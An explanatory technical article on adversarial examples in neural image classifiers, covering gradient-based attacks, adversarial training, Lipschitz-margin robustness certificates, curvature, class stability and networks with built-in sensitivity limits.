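# Stability and data-manifold geometry as explanations of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

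## Adversarial examples and the facts to be explained

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint computed pattern to the photograph, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the images with these figures. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

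Other cases are easy to produce. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin take a photograph that a network correctly labels "peacock" and, with changes the eye cannot detect, get the network to label it "scorpion", "Rottweiler" and "toaster". Some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. OpenAI describes a picture of a washer, printed on normal paper and photographed with a smartphone, that a classifier labels as a "safe". Such failures matter for face recognition, medical imaging and automated driving. They are also puzzling, because the same networks classify unmodified images very well.

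### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. Networks for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, commonly take 150,528 numbers as input. Researchers usually scale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

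A classifier is a function from such a list to a list of scores, one per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities, such as the panda's 57.7%. A neural network is a classifier made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function to every result and passes the list on.

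Training sets a network's weights $\theta$ by reducing a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the network does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images. Ordinary training therefore favours correct answers on the training images but does not explicitly constrain the network's answers on images that differ slightly from them.

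Two norms are standard for measuring how small a perturbation $\delta$ is. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. A perturbation budget is the largest norm an attacker may use. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each one by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Shifting all 3,072 values in an image by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. This is more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so figures for the two budgets are not interchangeable.

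With these terms the definition becomes exact. For an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, an attack succeeds, in the formulation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, if it finds a $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and the $p$ in the second condition specifies the norm. The budget limits the norm of the change as a rough proxy for resemblance between the altered input and the original, which is harder to write down. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out that a wrong answer would be trivial if the two inputs did not resemble each other, and that the interesting pairs are those that look identical to the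 human eye.

### How attacks work

An attacker can reuse the machinery of training. Instead of asking how the loss responds to each weight, the attacker holds the weights fixed and asks how it responds to each pixel value. For a small $\delta$ the loss changes almost linearly, by $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every entry by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its own derivative:

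$$x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this "fast gradient sign method" and used it to make the panda example. The increase is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so thousands of individually negligible changes can add up to a large one.

Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings any pixel value that has left the budget back within it. Attackers often run it from many random starting points. These attacks require access to the model's weights, which makes them white-box attacks. Without that access, an attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the model, or build a substitute model and attack that.

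The same calculation yields the main defence. Adversarial training replaces the training images by versions that are as misleading as possible within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

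The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization trains the network on whatever that search finds. If the inner maximum were exact and the loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation could fool the network on typical data. In practice, projected gradient descent only approximates the inner maximum. The four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, were trained against attacks of only three steps. Mądry and colleagues found reason to trust the approximation. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist.

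That gap between searching and proving affects every published figure for robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a budget. When the attacks fail on an image, a harmful perturbation may still exist that nobody has found, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the share of images that are truly safe. This bound can be loose. Defensive distillation, an early defence, reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then presented three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. The older attacks had been too weak to show that the defence did not make the network significantly safer. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, which makes results comparable, but those results are still upper bounds.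 Certified accuracy gives a lower bound because it counts only images for which a proof rules out every harmful perturbation within the budget.

### What an explanation has to account for

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet labelled every image in one randomly selected set of altered images "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later measurements also indicate that ordinary networks are normally vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues report a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255.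 An account that covers only unusual images, or images the network was already unsure about, would leave most adversarial examples unexplained.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits. Perturbations with an average size of 0.063 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet about half still received the right label. Training on noise is also a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on noisy digits had an error rate of 86.2% under the gradient-sign attack, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise or adversarial examples and 17.9% for one trained on gradient-sign examples. Nearly every image therefore has harmful directions around it,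 but they make up a small part of all directions, and a random change mostly cancels out along them.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the input space, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues soon found evidence against this. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the network misclassified it over a wide, continuous range, so the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

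Perturbations also transfer between models. In the 2013 experiments, one network's adversarial digits caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape trained on the same images, and 5.9% in a network trained on entirely different ones. These perturbations were the smallest that fooled the original network. When the experimenters enlarged them to a size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused error rates below 3% in both networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The cause must therefore lie in something that separately trained models share, such as the data, the training method or the kind of function they compute.

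Adversarial training makes networks considerably more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean inputs. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended models with AutoAttack, records the progress since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench's 186 models with that of undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model for each data set and budget, and the average loss of clean accuracy among robust models. The average includes only models for which someone has published the accuracy of an undefended network with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

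| Data set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost, in points (models compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 (30) |

Even the leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models at the ℓ∞ budgets thus fail under attack on about a fifth of the images they classify correctly without one. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. Bunzel also gives averages that fill in missing baselines with those of related architectures. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this changes the average little (7.59 points). For CIFAR-100, the substituted baselines look unreliable, since the 95.34% used for the top model is the related architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier task. The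 losses are averages over existing models, so they do not show that a loss is unavoidable.

Much of the progress came with large networks and training that takes a lot of compute. For the small network ResNet-18, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. It gives this as the best result for fast adversarial training, which saves time by training on attacks that take very little compute to generate. Without an added safeguard, about half of the paper's runs lost their robustness partway through training.

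The same changes rarely fool people, but this fact needs more qualification than the others. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) doubts that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even if forced to choose. It adds that this may have little to do with how people recognise objects, because human eyes have limited acuity and sensitivity to contrast, and many perturbations of this type are too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it. If so, the panda is weak evidence that humans and machines recognise objects differently. This explanation is less convincing for perturbations of 8/255, which a screen can show. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) presents images with stronger perturbations, built to fool several models at once, that also influence people who have only a short time to look. *Adversarial robustness does not entail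 human-aligned categorization* reports that even robust ImageNet classifiers sort images differently from humans.

### Stability and manifold geometry

One proposal attributes adversarial examples to instability in the function that the network computes. Stability concerns how much the output changes when the input changes, and it can be measured in several ways. These include the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs; the rate of change at a single image; the growth of a small difference from layer to layer; and the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different label. The measures can disagree, since a function may have a large Lipschitz constant only because it is steep in a region far from any image, which does not affect its answers on real images. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the sensitivity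 of each layer of AlexNet and warned that a large bound does not imply adversarial examples, whereas a small enough one rules them out. Bastounis and colleagues connect the problem to ill-conditioning, the term in numerical analysis for a calculation in which a small change in input can cause a large change in output. Ill-conditioning describes the failure precisely, but it does not yet explain why training should produce such functions or why they are so accurate on ordinary images.

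The other proposal explains adversarial vulnerability by the geometry of the data. Almost any list of 3,072 random numbers looks like static, so natural images occupy a very small part of the space of possible inputs. Many researchers assume that they lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training examples then determine the network's outputs along the surface but constrain them little in the directions that lead away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested something close to this when they wrote that an ordinarily trained network classifies correctly only on a "thin manifold" where the data occur. Explanations from manifold geometry therefore depend on where the data lie and on how close the surface is to inputs that the network assigns to other classes. The two proposals are compatible, since a network could be unstable mainly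 in the directions in which natural images never vary, but they suggest different remedies. If instability is the underlying cause, the natural step is to limit how strongly the network responds to any change in its input. If the underlying cause is the empty space around the data, it may be enough to move each input back to the surface before classifying it.

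## Sensitivity and margin

Limiting how strongly a network responds to changes in its input protects an image only if the highest class score is far enough above the next one. An attacker must close this gap to change the label, so the distance the image has to move depends on how large the gap is and how fast it can shrink.

Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores for an image $x$, before the final conversion into probabilities. The global Lipschitz constant of $F$ in the ℓ2 norm is the smallest number $L$ for which

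$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2 \quad\text{for all } x, y.$$

A local Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality for inputs near one image. The score margin $m(x)$ is the highest score minus the second highest. The margin is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The score margin is easy to compute from the network's output, but finding the margin requires searching thousands of dimensions around the image. A Lipschitz constant turns the score margin into a lower bound on the margin.

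### The radius guarantee

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. By definition, the list of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. In the worst case all of this movement goes into two scores: the winner falls by $a$ and a rival rises by $b$, with $a^2+b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$. The gap shrinks by $a+b$. For a fixed $a^2+b^2$ this sum is largest when $a=b$, where it equals $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

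$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Their proof also covers the case in which a different class becomes the runner-up, because the maximum of several scores cannot rise by more than the largest individual rise. A textbook chapter by Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, gives the smaller radius $m/(2L)$, which follows from allowing each of the two scores to change by the full $L\|\delta\|_2$. With $m=3$ and $L=5$, the two radii are 0.42 and 0.30, both below the perturbation limit of 0.5 commonly used for CIFAR-10.

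The guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. However, an image with a small guaranteed radius may still be far from the decision boundary.

Neither $m$ nor $L$ is informative alone. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies both the score margin and $L$ by 100, which leaves every decision and the guaranteed radius unchanged. However, the network's apparent confidence changes. In a two-class problem, a score margin of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 51%, and a score margin of 5 to more than 99%. High confidence is therefore no evidence of a large margin in input space. Nor is a small Lipschitz constant, because dividing the scores by 100 is enough to produce one. A classifier that gives every input the same scores has $L=0$, and no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless.

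### Local bounds and loose bounds

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced the global constant with a local one. They considered the difference between the winning score $f_c$ and each rival $f_j$ inside a ball of radius $R$ around the image. Let $G_j$ be the largest size that the gradient of this difference reaches in the ball, measured in the ℓq norm with $1/p+1/q=1$. Along the straight path from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the difference can shrink by at most $G_j\|\delta\|_p$. The class therefore cannot change if

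$$\|\delta\|_p < R \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p < \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{G_j}\ \text{ for every rival } j.$$

The cap at $R$ is necessary because the gradient bound applies only inside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may include points with larger gradients, so the best guarantee comes from the $R$ that balances these effects. For a linear classifier, the gradients are the same everywhere, and the formula gives the exact margin.

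They used local Lipschitz constants because an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. The transitions, where few images lie, would determine its global Lipschitz constant. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds. They evaluated the formula only for kernel methods (classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples) and for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with each added layer.

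The usual way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a deeper network is to bound the constant of each layer and multiply the results. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. The product is a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, the product of their constants is 100. Together, the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

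Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much such bounds lose on a small, ordinarily trained image network. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, equivalent to changing about nine pixels by one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97, roughly eighty times larger. They split this gap into three factors. The computed bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the local slope around each image instead of the global slope gained a factor of only 1.13, and a last factor of 1.82 separated the local estimate from the perturbations that the attack found. The split is approximate because a search may miss the steepest slopes, but for this network most of the loss clearly came from overestimating the constant, and little came from using a global constant instead of a local one. Training can also remove most of the loss. When they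 trained the network to keep the bound small relative to the score margin, the median guaranteed radius rose to 1.02. Other networks have such a limit built into their architecture.

### Many small changes to a linear score

The simplest classifier shows how a modest Lipschitz constant can coexist with an easy attack. Let the sign of a linear score $w\cdot x$ decide between two classes. The derivatives of the score are then the weights themselves, so the gradient-sign step shifts it by

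$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, an attack can shift the score by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. Any image whose score lies within 0.96 of zero can change class, although no single input contributes more than about 0.0003 to the shift. If the signs of the changes were random, as in noise, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be 0.017, about 55 times smaller.

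The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of this score is the length of $w$, which is only 0.55. But the attack has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so it can change the score by $0.55\times1.74$, which is again 0.96. The Lipschitz constant of the same score is 30.7, the sum of the absolute weights, when we measure perturbations by the largest change in any one input. Saying that a network has a small Lipschitz constant therefore means little without specifying the norm.

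Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this argument. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight $\bar w$, a linear model's output shifts by $\epsilon \bar w n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. They proposed that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Designers choose components such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune older, more curved components to stay in their nearly linear range.

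The success of the gradient-sign attack supported the hypothesis, since the attack treats the loss as linear. With $\epsilon=0.25$, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15% on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The hypothesis also explains why noise is ineffective, and it offers an explanation for transfer, because nearly linear models that learn similar weights will share their harmful directions.

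### Objections to the linearity hypothesis

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, $w\cdot x$ and the attacker's shift grow together and their ratio stays constant. To check this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with ℓ2 norms of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

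The experiment refutes the idea that more inputs always make a network more vulnerable. It is less decisive about other kinds of data, because enlarging an image adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so the digit's own score is bound to grow. If the added inputs had unrelated values, their contributions to the score would partly cancel, but an attacker could still change each one so that the effects add up. Vulnerability therefore depends on how closely natural images align with the weights, which the number of inputs alone does not determine.

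A second example from Tanay and Griffin shows that linearity is not sufficient either. They built two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and eventually white. By the time the classifier's label changes, a person would also give the image the new label. The images that fool linear classifiers on real digits also differ from the panda, because the changes are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by how the boundary lies relative to the data surface.

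*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, by Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), questions whether the fact that networks tolerate random noise better than attacks needs a special explanation, since even an optimal classifier tolerates more random noise than deliberate change. On this view, it is better to compare a network's worst-case robustness with the best that any classifier could achieve.

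They work this out for $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. A classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any perturbation up to about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is 39 for $d=3{,}072$. A linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right label and 0 for all others can be fooled by a perturbation whose size stays constant as $d$ grows. Each score must be zero on the other $d-1$ points, so it can depend only on the part of its own point that is perpendicular to all of them. An attacker needs to cancel only this perpendicular part, which has a length of about 1, while the whole point has a length of about $\sqrt d$.

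Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient's angle matters more than its size. In this example the two go together, because a weight vector almost at right angles to a point must be long to give that point a score of 1. Random points with unrelated labels are a poor model of photographs, many of which share a class, but the example shows that fitting the training labels exactly can force a linear model to rely on a small and easily altered part of each input.

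Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity hypothesis directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every point at which a given line passes from one region to another. The line between an image and its gradient-sign counterpart crossed many regions, whereas the strict form of the hypothesis implies that both lie in the same region. In one set of measurements on ordinarily trained networks, these lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as lines in random directions, although about a quarter of them crossed no more than the random lines did.

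The number of regions matters only if the slope differs between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way and found an average difference of more than 250%. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, a single gradient-sign step would already give the worst permitted perturbation. Projected gradient descent finds worse ones by recomputing the gradient, so the gradient must change within the budget. The gradient at an image is still a useful guide to a harmful direction, as the success of one-step attacks shows, but it is a poor guide to how large the perturbation must be to cause a misclassification.

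### Curvature and the distance to the boundary

A first-order estimate of the margin divides the score margin by its slope at the image, which amounts to treating the boundary as flat. Suppose that the score margin along the steepest direction is

$$m - at - \tfrac12\kappa t^2$$

after a step of length $t$, where $a$ is the initial slope and $\kappa$ measures curvature. With $m=a=1$, the first-order estimate of the distance is 1. If $\kappa=4$, the slope steepens along the way and the margin reaches zero at 0.5. If $\kappa=-0.4$, the slope flattens and the boundary is 1.38 away. For $\kappa$ below −0.5, this line never reaches the boundary at all. The estimate is worst where the initial slope is zero: it then puts the boundary infinitely far away, while with $\kappa=4$ the true distance is 0.71. A defence that merely flattens the gradient at each image can therefore look robust without being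 so.

Curvature can cause another error. If a boundary one unit straight ahead bends towards the image on both sides, its closest point can be off to the side. For example, the parabola $y = 1-2s^2$, which has a curvature of 4 at its vertex, comes within 0.66 of an image at the origin. The Lipschitz guarantee avoids both errors because it bounds the slope at every point and in every direction, but it is loose, as described above.

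In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. They then trained networks with a penalty on that curvature and obtained robustness comparable to that from adversarial training. Because they changed the curvature directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that low curvature contributes to robustness. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines through input space.

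These results count against the claim that networks fail because they are too linear, and against the suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that more nonlinear models would better resist attacks. Many small input changes can still add up to a large change in the score. A linear classifier has no curvature, yet the attack in the worked example succeeds against it, so low curvature helps only when the slope is also small relative to the score margin. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a shallow linear model cannot be constant near its training points and still give different points different outputs. A robust classifier needs to do both. It has to be almost flat around each image, which makes it locally linear, and change its answer between images of different classes, which makes it nonlinear overall.

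### Class stability

So far the Lipschitz constant has described scores. The labels themselves have no finite Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close while their labels, written as whole numbers, differ by at least 1. The ratio of output change to input change therefore has no upper limit. Liu and Hansen (2025) state in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* that on a connected set of inputs, no label function that takes more than one value is Lipschitz.

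The Lipschitz constant of the labeling function is finite if there is a gap between the classes. Suppose every input lies at least $\epsilon$ from zero, and the label is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The constant is then $1/(2\epsilon)$, which grows without limit as more data narrow the gap. Changing the second label from 1 to 1,000 also makes the constant a thousand times larger, although the classification problem is the same.

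Liu and Hansen propose measuring distances to the boundary instead. For a classifier $f$, let

$$h_f(x)=\inf\{\|x-z\| : f(z)\neq f(x)\}$$

be the margin at $x$. Their class stability is the integral of $h_f$ over the whole input domain. They illustrate it with functions on the interval from −1 to 1. A plain step at zero has class stability 1. Flipping the label at the two isolated points −0.5 and 0.5 lowers the value. A function that gives rational and irrational numbers opposite labels has class stability 0, since every point has differently labelled points arbitrarily close to it. All three have an infinite Lipschitz constant, so the new measure separates cases that the old one lumps together. The last function is also the picture of scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind. Liu and Hansen define a second version that ignores exceptions with zero volume, and under that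 version the three functions come out alike. The choice between the versions decides whether an isolated adversarial point counts at all.

An integral over volume is awkward for images, because almost all of the volume looks like static. A network could be very stable there and fragile around every photograph. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore take the average over the data distribution:

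$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,h_f(x)\,].$$

This quantity depends only on the classifier's decisions, so rescaling the scores or renaming the classes does not affect it. Suppose the sign of a single score $g$ decides between two classes. As in the radius guarantee, a step of length $r$ changes $g$ by at most $Lr$, so the margin is at least $|g(x)|/L$. The average of this ratio over the data, which von Berg and colleagues call normalised co-stability, is therefore a lower bound on $S(f)$. They use both measures to study how stability scales with model size.

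Class stability is an average, so it can hide fragile inputs. A classifier with a margin of 2 on half of the images and almost none on the rest scores about the same as one with a margin of 1 everywhere. Class stability also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. A larger value isn't always better, because an accurate classifier has to change its prediction where the true class changes. Computing class stability exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. Von Berg and colleagues estimate it by enlarging an attack step by step until the prediction changes, so the estimate is too high if the attack misses a closer adversarial example.

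### Transformers and text

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average over the sequence, and the weights depend on products between the vectors. Because of these products, self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose the vectors are one-dimensional and a token at 0 attends to two others at $R$ and $-R$. The weights are equal, so the output is 0. If the token moves by a tiny $\delta$, the output becomes $R\tanh(R\delta)$, or roughly $R^2\delta$. The output therefore changes about $R^2$ times as much as the input, which exceeds any fixed bound once $R$ is large enough.

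A finite Lipschitz constant exists if the vectors stay within a bounded region, and a local guarantee like that of Hein and Andriushchenko remains possible because attention is smooth. That guarantee's usefulness depends on how steep the network is around actual inputs. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that class stability suits transformers because its definition does not require the scores to be Lipschitz. But their experiments cover only fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they do not show how large transformers' margins are.

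For text, choosing a distance is a further difficulty. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review is a one-word edit that ought to change the predicted verdict, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve the verdict. A count of edited words therefore tracks meaning much less closely than a small pixel budget tracks the appearance of an image. Distances between token vectors are continuous, but most points between those vectors correspond to no token. If the guaranteed ball around a word's vector contains no other word, the guarantee is true but rules out no attack that substitutes a real word. The definitions of margin and class stability apply to text given a distance, but a large value of either is reassuring only if nearby texts should receive the same label.

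## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Ordinary training sets no limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, and computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. A designer can avoid this problem by fixing an upper limit $L$ on the constant before training. Certifying a prediction then takes a single run of the network, because the prediction cannot change within a radius equal to the score margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a score margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L=1$ had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

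### Bounding each layer

The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix $W$ is its largest singular value, written $\|W\|$. For a network of $K$ layers with ReLU between them, multiplying the layers' constants gives

$$L \le \|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| .$$

If a network has three layers, each with norm 2, then $L$ is at most $2^3 = 8$. For an image with a score margin of 4, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below $4/(8\sqrt2)\approx 0.35$ can change the label. With ten such layers, the bound on $L$ would be 1,024 and the threshold would be about 0.003.

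This product can be much larger than the true constant. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,2)$ both have norm 2, which gives a bound of 4, but applying one after the other just multiplies the input by 0.2. A certified radius based on the product is therefore twenty times smaller than one based on the true constant.

Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value, so every layer has norm 1 and the whole network has $L\le1$. This makes the bound convenient but no tighter. The two matrices become $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.05)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.05,\,1)$, which together shrink every input to a twentieth of its size. The score margins shrink accordingly, but the limit is 1, so the certificate is still twenty times too small.

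The calculation also has to be sound. Programs usually estimate the largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this error by approaching from above. Rounding causes a separate problem because the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that someone who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. He proposes bounding the rounding error separately over the whole ball of perturbations.

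### Layers that preserve length

The product bound is exact for the weight matrices if each one preserves the length of every vector. Such matrices are orthogonal, meaning $W^\top W=I$, and all their singular values equal 1. Any remaining looseness comes from the nonlinear functions between them. ReLU, for example, erases differences between negative numbers. Designers of these networks often replace it with MaxMin, which sorts the numbers in pairs and preserves the vector's length.

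It is hard to keep a matrix orthogonal while gradient descent changes it. An early approach added a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ to the training loss, but this only pushes the matrix towards orthogonality and doesn't strictly limit the layer's sensitivity. Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute an orthogonal one from it, for instance $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$. In two dimensions, $\theta-\theta^\top$ has zeros on the diagonal and $a$ and $-a$ off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $a$, so the layer remains a rotation whatever value gradient descent gives $a$.

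Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top ,$$

which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the rest alone. It needs no iterative approximation, and a narrow $V$ keeps it cheap. They built a network called BRONet from these layers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dispense with the unconstrained matrix and move the weights directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to most updates, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

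Other direct parameterisations include the nonlinear function in the layer. An example is

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every nonzero $W$ and has its origin in a differential equation. With a single input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, it reduces to $-|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

### What the limit costs

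Requiring $L=1$ on its own still allows every decision boundary that an ordinary network can produce, since rescaling the scores changes no decision. But it does limit the score margins of two images in different classes, which can add up to at most $\sqrt2\,r$ if the images are a distance $r$ apart.

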